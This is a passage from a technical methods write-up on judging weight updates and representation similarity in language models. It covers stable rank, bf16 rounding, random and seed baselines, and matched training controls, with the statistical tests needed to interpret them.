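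An accidental comparison in the OLMo 2 1B series shows that a weight difference can have a much lower stable rank than Gaussian noise without being a fine-tuning update. Altaf first subtracted the main version of the released base model from the released SFT model. The difference had a stable rank of 0.077, against 0.336 for noise. But the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was 0.00, so the SFT model can't have come from that base model, or even from the same initialization. Its likely parent was a checkpoint that the developers had published separately, whose weights had a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the SFT model's. The update measured from that parent had a stable rank of 0.080, close to that of the first difference.

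The unrelated pair looks like an update because each trained matrix has strong directions of its own, and their difference contains both sets. A stable rank far below that of noise is evidence that training shaped the matrices, but not that one model descends from the other. Checking the cosine similarity first takes very little compute and would keep an unrelated pair from being mistaken for an update. A low stable rank also doesn't show that instruction data had a special effect, since Altaf's Wikipedia and code runs on Qwen ended at nearly the same value.

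### The rounding floor

Developers usually release weights in bfloat16 (bf16), the coarse number format behind the apparent sparsity that Shenfeld and colleagues found in RL updates. A bf16 number keeps eight significant bits, so the numbers next to a weight $w$ are between $|w|/256$ and $|w|/128$ away. For instance, a weight of 0.75 has neighbours at about 0.746 and 0.754, so if training adds 0.001, the result rounds back to 0.75. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports that in SmolVLA, a robot-control model, an update of 0.00001 can't change any weight larger than about 0.004. In the part of the model that produces actions, 88% of the weights are larger than that.

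If the optimizer stores weights in bf16, it loses these small steps permanently. Altaf's first round of experiments stored weights this way, and between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed. Many training systems avoid this problem by keeping a finer fp32 copy, in which small steps accumulate until they are large enough to appear in bf16. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports that during RL on Qwen3-1.7B, each optimizer step changed only 0.4–0.5% of the weights in the bf16 copy used to generate answers.

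Rounding also complicates counts of unchanged weights. Mukherjee and colleagues reported that RL leaves between 68.5% and 96% of weights unchanged, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by at most 0.00001. But the spacing of bf16 numbers depends on the size of the weight, so a fixed tolerance can miss real changes in small weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a relative tolerance that amounts to checking whether the stored values are identical. In their own selection of models, 36–92% of weights were unchanged after RL and 0.6–18.8% after SFT. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity in RL updates.

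Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because different RL runs from the same model tend to change the same weights. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of weights changed in both divided by the number changed in at least one. If two runs change fractions $p$ and $q$ of the weights at random positions, the expected overlap is $pq/(p+q-pq)$, or 0.43 when both fractions are 0.6. In one layer's query matrices, the overlap averaged 0.58 across five runs with different data and RL methods, compared with the 0.43 expected for random positions.

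This random baseline is too easy to beat. All five runs start from the same weights, and smaller weights need smaller updates to change their bf16 values, so even unrelated random updates would tend to change the same weights. A fairer baseline would add random updates of the same size to the starting model, round the results to bf16 and measure how much the sets of changed weights overlap.

When both checkpoints are in bf16, their difference also contains the rounding errors of each. Altaf estimated how many directions these errors could account for by simulating them. For every weight in both checkpoints, the simulation draws an error of up to half the local bf16 spacing. The largest singular value of the resulting matrix of errors is the rounding floor, and rounding alone can't produce a direction stronger than this. In most released pairs at least 91% of the update's directions were above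 the floor. The last two stages of OLMo 2 1B were very different:

| OLMo 2 1B stage | Size of update relative to weights | Entries exactly zero | Directions above floor | Threshold count | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.8% | 0% | not computed | 0.939 | 0.080 |
| DPO | 0.4% | 39% | 13% | 0.908 | 0.012 |
| RL | 0.3% | 52% | 3% | 0.922 | 0.013 |

The threshold counts suggest that the DPO and RL updates use more than 90% of the available directions, but rounding may account for most of these. The simulation somewhat overstates the effect of rounding because it treats the errors in the two checkpoints as independent. When a weight barely moves, both checkpoints often store the same number, so the errors cancel. The many zero entries are direct evidence of this, and they also show how much of the update is missing from the released weights. Stable rank is less sensitive to rounding,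 which mainly adds many weak directions, but Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from such small updates.

Updates of this size are common. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) compared model weights before and after post-training. In all twelve cases that started from an SFT model, preference or RL training changed the weights by less than 1% of their size. The near-full ranks that Mukherjee and colleagues found in bf16 checkpoints may therefore also be partly due to rounding.

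### Random updates of the same size

Some studies compare the whole weight matrix before and after training instead of measuring the update. By Weyl's inequality, an update can't change any singular value of the matrix by more than the update's own largest singular value. A small update therefore barely changes the matrix's large singular values, however much it changes the model's behavior.

A layer's function can change greatly while its singular values stay the same. Suppose a layer doubles its first input and leaves its second unchanged, and after training it does the reverse. Its singular values are 2 and 1 both before and after, so every measure of rank is unchanged.

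Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timber*, compared the effective rank of weight matrices in seven base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families with that of their post-trained versions. The values were almost identical. One attention matrix in Qwen3-14B, for example, had an effective rank of 935 in both versions. They took this as evidence that post-training is superficial, meaning that it mostly draws out what the base model had already learned. They also inferred that post-training largely preserves the directions of the weight matrices, but effective rank depends only on singular values, not on directions.

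The measurement is sound. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) found that post-training multiplies the main singular values by nearly the same factor, which would leave effective rank unchanged. Qi and colleagues found that stable rank changed by at most 3.2% across 42 comparisons. The largest change was in MiMo-7B, whose average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 9.6% to 65.6% after SFT.

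Altaf tested the inference by replacing the real update with a random one of the same size. For each weight matrix $W$ with update $\Delta W$, the procedure draws a Gaussian matrix $G$ and forms

$$W+G\,\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F}{\lVert G\rVert_F}$$

so that the random change has exactly as much energy as the real one. Matching by energy is reasonable for Gaussian noise. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (2024), the loss after adding Gaussian matrices depended on their total size, but not on whether their rank was 4 or 256.

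Across the seven base and instruction-tuned pairs, neither the real nor the random updates moved effective rank by more than 0.5%. Altaf then tested versions of Qwen3-0.6B on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics:

| Version of Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% | – |
| Base model plus Gaussian update (two draws) | 4.1% and 4.8% | 0.50% |
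| Base model plus random directions with the real singular values | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 64.5% | 0.13% |

A random update that hardly changed effective rank destroyed most of the model's ability to solve these problems. Many of the model's answers hit the length limit, but even among those that finished, only 7–8% were correct, compared with 63% for the base model. Giving the random update the same singular values as the real one didn't help, so the updates' directions explain why only the real one produced a working assistant.

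The comparison between the base and instruction-tuned models is less controlled, because each got a prompt in its own format. With the base model's prompt, the base model plus the real update scored only 19.9%, although 42% of its finished answers were correct. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, would have been misleading. On Wikipedia text, it rose from 18.1 to 33.1 with a random update and to 50.1 with the real one. The real update raised it more because an instruction-tuned model is worse at continuing plain text.

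These results show that an unchanged effective rank doesn't imply a superficial change, since it could also result from deep training or damage. They don't show that post-training is deep, and they don't affect the separate evidence for superficiality that comes from comparing the outputs of base and post-trained models. The real updates changed effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than random ones, so post-training isn't random in this respect, but this is little evidence of how much it changed what the model can do. The test of damage also covers only one model and one benchmark.

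Qi and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the part of each update that only strengthens or weakens the pretrained directions. In 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had improved accuracy in mathematics, accuracy stayed within 4.3 points of the full post-trained model's. The exception, a small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one, lost 20.3 points. So in most of these models, the gains depended on changes that may barely appear in a list of singular values.

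Timber, a method from Wu and colleagues, computes the effective rank of an update, keeps that many of its strongest directions and weakens the rest. Because an update's effective rank is close to that of noise, Timber keeps most of the directions. In Qwen3-0.6B, it kept 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy, leaving little to weaken.

Wu and colleagues reported that Timber raised this model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, from 23.7% to 28.8%. Using somewhat different test settings, Altaf found a change of less than one point, with an uncertainty of about three points. On GSM8K, the recommended version of Timber had no measurable effect, while shrinking the whole update by about a quarter raised accuracy by 3.4 points.

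## Repeated training with different random seeds

Rerunning training with a different random seed gives a more realistic baseline than a random matrix scaled to the size of the weight update, because training doesn't move weights in arbitrary directions. The seed is a number that determines a run's random choices, which in pretraining include the initial weights and the order of the data. A later stage inherits its starting weights, so the seed affects only the order of the data, the initial values of any new layers and, in RL, which answers the model samples.

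### Separate pretraining and repeat runs

Researchers use "different seeds" to describe both models pretrained separately from different random weights and repeat runs from one checkpoint. Only repeat runs measure how much the results of a later training stage vary between reruns, because they start with the same neuron positions and feature directions as the model under study.

Neyshabur and colleagues measured CKA in layer 1 of chest X-ray classifiers. It was 0.46 between the fine-tuned network and its parent, compared with 0.82 between repeat fine-tuning runs and 0.01 between networks trained from random weights. Fine-tuning therefore changed the layer much more than a new seed does, although a comparison with the 0.01 alone would suggest that it hardly changed the layer.

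*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports the same inheritance in language models. An algorithm for matching the neurons of attention heads across fine-tuning runs left them all in place. However, unlike the image classifier runs, these runs didn't always end in one region of good solutions, and seemed to favour a small set of regions. Two or three repeat runs may therefore all end in the same region and make the noise look smaller than it is.

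Repeat runs also show how much of a weight update is reproducible. Suppose each run moves the weights by a shift $m$ that all runs share, plus a random part of average squared size $\sigma^2$ that is independent between runs. The average squared distances are then

$$D_{\text{parent}}^2=\lVert m\rVert^2+\sigma^2,\qquad D_{\text{repeat}}^2=2\sigma^2$$

where $D_{\text{parent}}$ is the distance from a run to its starting checkpoint and $D_{\text{repeat}}$ the distance between two runs. The shared part of the squared movement is $1-D_{\text{repeat}}^2/(2D_{\text{parent}}^2)$. Applied to the weight distances that Neyshabur and colleagues measured, this gives:

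| Fine-tuning data | Distance to parent | Distance between repeat runs | Shared part of squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 237 | 200 | 64% |
| Clip art | 157 | 178 | 36% |
| Quick sketches | 195 | 219 | 37% |
| Photographs | 165 | 193 | 31% |

In three of the four cases, the repeat runs are farther from each other than from their parent. These updates are still more than noise, because pure noise would put two runs 1.41 times as far from each other as from their parent, and the actual ratios are 1.12 to 1.17. Requiring the parent to be the most distant model can therefore miss a real change, since this happens only if the shift the runs share is larger than the noise.

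Separately trained models are the right comparison for some other questions. *Lost but not erased* (2026) looks for traces of a first language in speech models later trained on a second. It measures how similar 500 speech stimuli are to one another within each model, then compares those similarities across models. Its upper reference is the agreement between models that started from different random weights and learned only the second language. A model trained on both languages would have adapted fully to the second if it reached that level. Repeat runs from the bilingual model's first checkpoint couldn't provide this reference, because they would all contain the same traces of the first language.

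### Testing similarity measures against seeds

Ding and colleagues used different seeds to test the similarity measures themselves. They checked whether a measure gives a high score to two networks that differ only in seed, and whether it detects the loss of information that matters. The second test is the deletion experiment in which CKA failed to detect a large fall in accuracy.

They compared CKA with two older kinds of measure. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each representation, along which the inputs' positions correlate most strongly. Its projection-weighted version, PWCCA, averages these correlations with more weight on the directions that account for more of the representation. The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible.

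To test the effect of the random seed, Ding and colleagues compared five pairs of separately pretrained BERT models. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other than from *any* layer of its own model. PWCCA therefore gave a change of seed more weight than even large differences in depth, although depth strongly affects the information a simple classifier can extract from a layer and the seed affects it only weakly. CKA did better, with the two seventh layers closer together than layers 7 and 4, or 7 and 10, of one model. Under Procrustes, the two seventh layers were closer together than two layers of one model only when those layers were four or five steps apart.

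The deletion test reversed the order. The sentiment classifier's accuracy started at 80%.

| Measure | Directions deleted before the change exceeds the seed difference | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Both failures follow from how the measures weight directions. Suppose two representations use the same directions but stretch them by different amounts, $a_i$ and $b_i$. CCA ignores the stretching, so noise in weak directions can count heavily. Procrustes adds up the squared differences $(a_i-b_i)^2$. CKA adds up the products of squares $a_i^2b_i^2$, so a direction with a tenth of the largest stretch in both representations contributes a ten-thousandth as much as the largest. A high CKA between a model and its descendant is therefore mostly evidence about the few strongest directions.

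Rerun noise can include differences that affect behaviour. Ding and colleagues also examined 100 models that other researchers had fine-tuned from a single BERT checkpoint, changing only the seed. The models performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentences designed to defeat a shortcut based on shared words. The farther a model's representations were from those of the most accurate model, the larger its gap in accuracy tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for PWCCA. All three measures used only activations from ordinary sentences. A change within rerun noise is therefore no larger than the recipe's uncontrolled variation, but it may still affect behaviour.

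### Language models pretrained more than once

Public sets of repeated pretraining runs show how much models vary with the seed. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) provides 25 versions of BERT trained with different initial weights and data orders. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extends the Pythia family of language models to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run.

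The Pythia runs reached similar accuracy but often chose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. The models may all have begun by choosing the same wrong answers, so the early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

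Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked the same models' next-token probabilities and found four phases. Until about step 16, all models gave nearly equal probability to every token. They then rapidly became more alike until step 256, as they learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, their predictions kept improving but became less alike, as each model began to use context in its own way. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

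Seed noise therefore depends on model size and the point in training. It also depends on the inputs, since the models agreed much better on frequent tokens and function words than on rare tokens and content words. These results measure outputs, and internal representations may not follow the same phases. Fehlauer and colleagues used only five of the ten seeds, including seed 3, which van der Wal and colleagues identified as one of two outlier runs at 410 million parameters.

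In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained invertible neural networks to map the internal representations of one MultiBERT onto those of another. Shallow layers were generally more alike across seeds than deep ones, and attention weights were more alike than representations. The noise level measured in one layer is therefore a poor guide to the noise in another.

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how models distribute attention over the tokens of a text, and calls the agreement between reruns a "seed ceiling". The agreement between each Pythia run and the average of the other nine runs of the same size was 0.78 at 14 million parameters, 0.95 at 160 million and 0.94 at 410 million. The study's main result, an agreement of 0.87 among different language models, should therefore be judged against 0.94 or 0.95 rather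 than 1.

This ceiling applies only to comparisons with an average. Averaging removes much of the noise from individual runs, so a model agrees better with an average than with another single model. If agreement behaves like a correlation, and two runs agree at $\rho$, then one run agrees with the average of $m$ others at

$$\rho_{\text{avg}}=\rho\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}}$$

The formula fits the study's own figures well. Pairs of its 67 language models agreed at 0.75 on average, from which the formula correctly predicts the measured agreement of 0.86 between one model and the other 66. By the same formula, a ceiling of 0.94 with nine other runs corresponds to about 0.90 between two runs, so a score for two individual models should be compared with 0.90.

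Variation between seeds also depends on the training recipe. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), the CKA between seeds varied considerably when networks learned a single task, but it was never below 0.89 when they learned two. A baseline measured with one recipe may therefore not hold for another, even with the same architecture.

High agreement across seeds can also come from comparing something other than the representations themselves. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) studied models trained on formal logic before ordinary text. They computed the CKA between every pair of layers within each model, and the resulting maps had correlations above 0.99 across three seeds. This shows that the seeds produced nearly the same pattern of similarity between layers, but not that a layer in one run resembles the same layer in another. Shuffling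 the order of one model's inputs in the same way at every layer would leave its map unchanged but reduce its layers' similarity to those in the other runs to chance.

### Repeat runs of fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) fine-tuned ALBERT, a 24-layer language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The later layers then differed greatly from every layer of the original model. But when Phang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with another seed, the later layers of the two fine-tuned models resembled each other. The change was therefore large and reproducible, much like the one in the chest X-ray classifiers.

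However, a change can be reproducible without being important. Phang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a related model, on restaurant and business reviews. When they then removed its last four layers, accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 95.5%, so much of the change in those layers contributed little to the task.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used repeat runs to find out where a model's cognitive biases come from. They fine-tuned two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on both models' instruction data, with three seeds per combination. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data, and the seed had only a small effect. In their causal model, they assume that the seed affects observed behaviour but doesn't reshape the underlying representations. One could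 test this assumption by measuring how similar the repeat runs' representations are, but not from the bias scores.

### How many runs are needed

Suppose a researcher uses $R$ repeat runs as the baseline and wants to know whether one further model differs from them. The researcher scores each model, for example by its average similarity to all the others. If the further model were another run of the same recipe, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the $R+1$ scores. As with shuffled inputs, the smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/(R+1)$. With five repeat runs, this minimum is about 0.17, however extreme the further model's score is. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 repeat runs.

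Repeating both of the recipes being compared is far more efficient. If each run gets one number, such as its similarity to the common starting checkpoint, the researcher can reassign the recipe labels in every possible way and count how often the difference between the two groups is at least as large as the observed one. With three runs of each recipe, there are 20 ways to assign the labels.

| Design, with the direction of the effect predicted in advance | Total runs | Smallest p-value |
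|---|---|---|
| One run of the new recipe, 19 of the old | 20 | 0.05 |
| Three runs of each | 6 | 0.05 |
| Four runs of each | 8 | 0.014 |
| Five matched pairs | 10 | 0.031 |

In the last design, each pair shares a starting checkpoint or a seed, and labels are exchanged only within pairs. Sellam and colleagues recommend pairing when an intervention can be applied to several pretrained models, because differences between the parent models then largely cancel. If the test only measures whether runs of the same recipe are more alike than runs of different recipes, swapping the two recipe labels doesn't change the test statistic, so the smallest possible p-value with three unpaired runs of each recipe is 0.10.

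Assuming a distribution for the noise can reduce the number of runs needed. If the scores are normally distributed, a sixth run is unusually low at the 5% level when it is more than 2.3 standard deviations below the average of the first five. But two of the ten largest Pythia models had sudden spikes in training loss and unusually low final accuracy. Noise with such outliers isn't normally distributed, and five runs may easily include none of them.

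### Pairs, layers and inputs

Ten runs give 45 pairs, but not 45 independent measurements. One odd run lowers nine of the pairwise scores at once. To see how much this matters, suppose the similarity of runs $i$ and $j$ is $\mu+a_i+a_j$, where $a_i$ expresses how typical run $i$ is and has variance $\sigma_a^2$. The true variance of the average over all pairs, and the variance one would calculate by treating the pairs as independent, are

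$$\text{true}=\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{R},\qquad \text{naive}=\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{R(R-1)}$$

The naive standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{R-1}$, which is 3 for ten runs.

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) handles this problem by also comparing each of ten runs with the average of the other nine. Its tests between training objectives pair runs that share a seed. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa five times and averaged the agreement over all ten pairs of runs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy varied by less than half a point, yet two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. The average summarizes those five runs fairly, but its uncertainty should be based on five runs rather than ten pairs.

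Adding layers or inputs doesn't show how much results vary between runs either. Testing one pair of models on 100,000 texts gives a very precise similarity score for those two models, but it can't tell us what a third run would score. A 14-layer model has 91 pairs of layers, but they all come from one run and may shift together. Sellam and colleagues distinguish between an artifact, which is one trained model, and the procedure that produced it. Conclusions about the procedure need variation over runs, because variation over inputs only supports conclusions about the artifact.

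Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap draws runs and test inputs separately, with replacement, recomputes the result, and repeats this many times to estimate the uncertainty from both sources. The proof covers measurements that average a score over inputs, such as accuracy. It doesn't cover CKA, which isn't such an average, though Sellam and colleagues expect the method to work more widely. When the method is applied to pairwise similarities, pairs that match a run with itself must be left out, because their similarity is always 1.

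### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher repeats an RL stage five times from one checkpoint and computes debiased CKA in a layer chosen in advance.

| | Run B | Run C | Run D | Run E | Starting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| Run B | | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.971 | 0.943 |
| Run C | | | 0.984 | 0.969 | 0.940 |
| Run D | | | | 0.970 | 0.942 |
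| Run E | | | | | 0.934 |

The runs have an average similarity of 0.979 with each other and 0.940 with the starting checkpoint. Every score in the last column is lower than every score between runs. The scores come from only six models, and the starting checkpoint is the least similar to the others, so the correct rank-based p-value is 1/6. A rank test that treated the five scores in the last column and the ten scores between runs as independent would incorrectly give 1/3,003, or 0.0003.

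Run E is unusual, and it affects four of the ten scores between runs. Treating those ten as independent gives their average a standard error of 0.0025. A better estimate comes from recomputing the average five times, leaving out one run each time. The result is about 0.978 without A, B, C or D, and 0.985 without E. The standard error from this method, known as the jackknife, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{R}\sum_i(\bar s_{-i}-\bar s)^2}\approx 0.006$$

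where $\bar s_{-i}$ is the average without run $i$ and $\bar s$ is the mean of these five averages.

By the same method, the gap between 0.979 and 0.940 has a standard error of 0.0045. The gap is more than eight times its standard error, which is good evidence that the stage changed the layer by more than rerun noise. The p-value is 1/6 because there were few runs, not because the effect is small. Reporting all the scores, as in the table, lets readers see both the number of runs and the size of the gap.

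### When a change does not exceed the noise

Suppose that in an earlier layer the five runs have similarities of 0.991, 0.988, 0.990, 0.986 and 0.990 with the starting checkpoint, and average 0.985 with each other. The runs are now closer on average to the starting checkpoint than to each other, but this doesn't show that the stage left the layer unchanged. In the clip-art networks, repeat runs were also farther from each other than from their parent, although about a third of the squared movement was common to both runs. With few runs, a test may also have too little power to detect a change.

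Showing that a change is negligible requires an equivalence test. The researcher first decides how large a change would still be negligible, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. Say the margin is 0.02, so that the average similarity must be above 0.98. The five scores average 0.989, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The lower end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval is

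$$0.989-2.13\times\frac{0.002}{\sqrt5}\approx 0.987$$

This is above 0.98, so the change is negligible by the chosen standard. With a margin of 0.01, the same data would fail the test, because the average itself is below 0.99. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the scores can therefore get either answer.

One bound is enough here because similarity can't exceed 1. A comparison between two recipes needs two bounds, since either recipe could change the model more. The usual procedure tests separately that the difference is above the negative margin and that it is below the positive one, and both tests must succeed.

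The margin should depend on what the layer does. CKA can change little even when accuracy falls a lot, as the deletion test showed, so a drop of 0.02 isn't necessarily harmless. To set the margin, one could delete directions from the starting checkpoint until a classifier loses, say, one point of accuracy, and use the CKA at that stage. Passing the test would still show only that CKA changed little, since fine-tuning may alter weak directions that the classifier doesn't use.

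### Cost and models with only one run

Pretraining a model many times takes a lot of compute, even at small scale. Each MultiBERT took 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,728 chip-hours. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the compute required. They mention ten 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 210 billion tokens, but the checkpoints aren't public. Cheng and colleagues had enough compute to run three seeds only at 10 billion tokens, so their main comparison, at 100 billion tokens, uses one run per recipe.

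Researchers can measure the rerun noise of a later stage by repeating only that stage from a fixed checkpoint, which usually takes much less compute than repeating pretraining. If the stage's data and recipe are public, three to five repeat runs may be feasible even when a second pretraining run isn't. Itzhak and colleagues reduced the compute further by using low-rank (LoRA) updates, but that is a different recipe, and its noise may differ from that of full fine-tuning. Repeating only the last part of a stage is another option, but it probably understates the noise because the runs share everything up to that point.

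Smaller models can help if even one repeat run is too expensive. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked how well simple classifiers could read linguistic information from the Pythia models, and how quickly the relevant directions shifted during training. The curves for different model sizes had average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. But correlation ignores differences in level, and the seed ceiling for attention rose from 0.78 to about 0.94 over the same range of sizes. The two outliers also appeared only in the largest models. Small models may therefore help predict when a large one will change most, but they are less reliable for setting a threshold such as 0.94.

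When a model can be trained only once, the training log is still worth checking, because both Pythia outliers had visible spikes in their loss. A similarity score from a single run can measure how much that model's representations changed between two checkpoints, but it can't show how much of that change another run of the same recipe would reproduce.

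## Continued pretraining and other training matched in amount

Repeat runs all train on the same kind of data, so a change they share could come from that data or from further training in general. A matched control, which starts from the same checkpoint and gets the same amount of training but without the content under study, can separate the two.

### Building a matched control

The most general control is continued pretraining. The researcher starts two runs from the same checkpoint, one for the stage under study and one on ordinary text such as web pages, with the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and amount of training. The researcher then compares each resulting model with the checkpoint, using the same inputs, layer and similarity measure. If the control's similarity to the checkpoint is as low as that of the model from the stage under study, the size of the change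 is no evidence that the stage's content mattered.

Two runs can move equally far from their parent in different ways, so it also helps to compare the descendants with each other. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of inner products, which means that three scores are enough to calculate how far the two changes agree:

$$\rho=\frac{s_{AC}-s_{PA}\,s_{PC}}{\sqrt{(1-s_{PA}^2)(1-s_{PC}^2)}}$$

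Here $s_{PA}$ is the CKA between the parent and the model from the stage under study, $s_{PC}$ the CKA between the parent and the control, and $s_{AC}$ the CKA between the two descendants. The agreement is 1 if both runs changed the table in the same direction and 0 if their changes are unrelated. If both descendants score 0.94 with the parent, a score of 0.88 with each other would mean their changes are unrelated, while a score of 0.98 would give an agreement of 0.83. The five hypothetical RL runs in the previous section, which averaged 0.979 with each other and 0.940 with their parent, have an agreement of 0.82. A control that reached 0.83 would therefore have made the same change as a rerun of RL.

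The control has rerun noise of its own, so it needs repeating as much as the stage does.

### What "the same amount" means

No control can match a stage in every respect, and each choice answers a different question.

| Held equal | Question the control answers | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | Would this much other text have changed the model as much? | Steps, size of the weight update |
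| Optimizer steps and learning-rate schedule | Would as many steps of this kind on other text have done so? | Tokens, size of the weight update |
| Size of the weight update | Does this update alter the activations more than another of equal size? | Tokens, steps |
| Change in outputs | Does the stage alter the internals more than other training with as much effect on behaviour? | Tokens, steps, size of the weight update |

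Training runs that use the same number of tokens can take very different numbers of optimizer steps. Altaf compared fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B with noise. The instruction and code runs used the same number of tokens, but the instruction run took 1,840 steps and the code run only 680, because each step used 16 sequences of any length up to 512 tokens and code files are longer than instruction examples. A second code run took 1,820 steps and used about 2.7 times as many tokens as the first.

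The number of steps also largely determined the size of the update. The optimizer, AdamW, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, which leaves the learning rate to set most of the step's length. If successive steps were unrelated, the total movement would grow with the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. Scaling up from the short code run, whose update had a size of 6.3, gives these predictions:

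| Run on Qwen2.5-0.5B | Steps | Predicted size | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, longer run | 1,820 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Instructions | 1,840 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Wikipedia | 1,910 | 10.6 | 12.1 |
| DPO, at a quarter of the learning rate | 570 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Only the Wikipedia run is clearly off, by 14%. The low learning rate and short length of the DPO run therefore account for its tiny update, without any appeal to preferences. A control with a different learning rate would be nearly useless for judging the size of an update. Pretraining usually ends at a very low learning rate and later stages often raise it again, so if a control kept pretraining's final rate, its weights would change too little. The control should use the same learning rate schedule as the stage under study.

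Training runs matched in token count may still differ in how many of those tokens contribute to the loss. Altaf's instruction runs processed as much text as the Wikipedia and code runs, but they computed the loss only on answer tokens, while the other runs computed it on every token.

The choice between matching runs by training text and matching them by number of steps can reverse a result. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) compares ways of adding Nepali tokens to a model's vocabulary before further pretraining. One method encodes Nepali text in less than half as many tokens as another, so it needs 26% fewer steps to cover the same training data. On a Qwen model, this method was about 0.010 bits per byte worse than the other when both runs used the same text, and 0.010 better when both took the same number of steps. On a Llama model, it was worse either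 way. These results measure prediction error, not internals, but a similarity score depends on the same choice.

### Instruction data against Wikipedia and code

Altaf's runs are the most direct test of whether instruction tuning leaves a special mark on the weights. The stable ranks, as fractions of full rank, were these:

| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 0.025 |
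| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Code, equal tokens | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Code, equal steps | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Noise | 0.436 | 0.354 |

With equal tokens, training Qwen on instructions, Wikipedia or code gives indistinguishable results. Every difference between them is below 0.005, with a 95% interval that includes zero. A second seed with a new data sample moved each value by at most 0.0014. On SmolLM2 the kind of data matters: the differences are many times larger than the 0.0003 by which second seeds moved the results. Still, the result for instructions lies between those for Wikipedia and code, so instructions don't stand out from ordinary text.

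Matching steps instead of tokens changes the conclusion for code on Qwen, because the gap to instructions grows from 0.003 to 0.017, well above the seed noise. The Wikipedia run is the better control because it nearly matches the instruction run in both tokens and steps. It differs from the instruction run by 0.004 on Qwen, which could be chance, and by 0.005 on SmolLM2, which is a quarter of the Wikipedia value. However, the intervals describe variation between layers, and two seeds give only a rough idea of variation between runs.

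Two updates can have similar stable ranks but point in different directions. To compare directions, Altaf took the 16 strongest output directions of each update, $U_A$ and $U_B$, and computed their overlap $\lVert U_A^\top U_B\rVert_F^2/16$. This overlap is 1 for identical subspaces, and averages 0.04 on Qwen and 0.02 on SmolLM2 when one of the subspaces is random. Altaf also computed the cosine between the two updates, treating each matrix as one long vector.

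| Pair of updates | Overlap, Qwen | Overlap, SmolLM2 | Cosine, Qwen | Cosine, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.189 | 0.420 |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.080 | 0.329 |
| Code, two seeds | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.083 | 0.337 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

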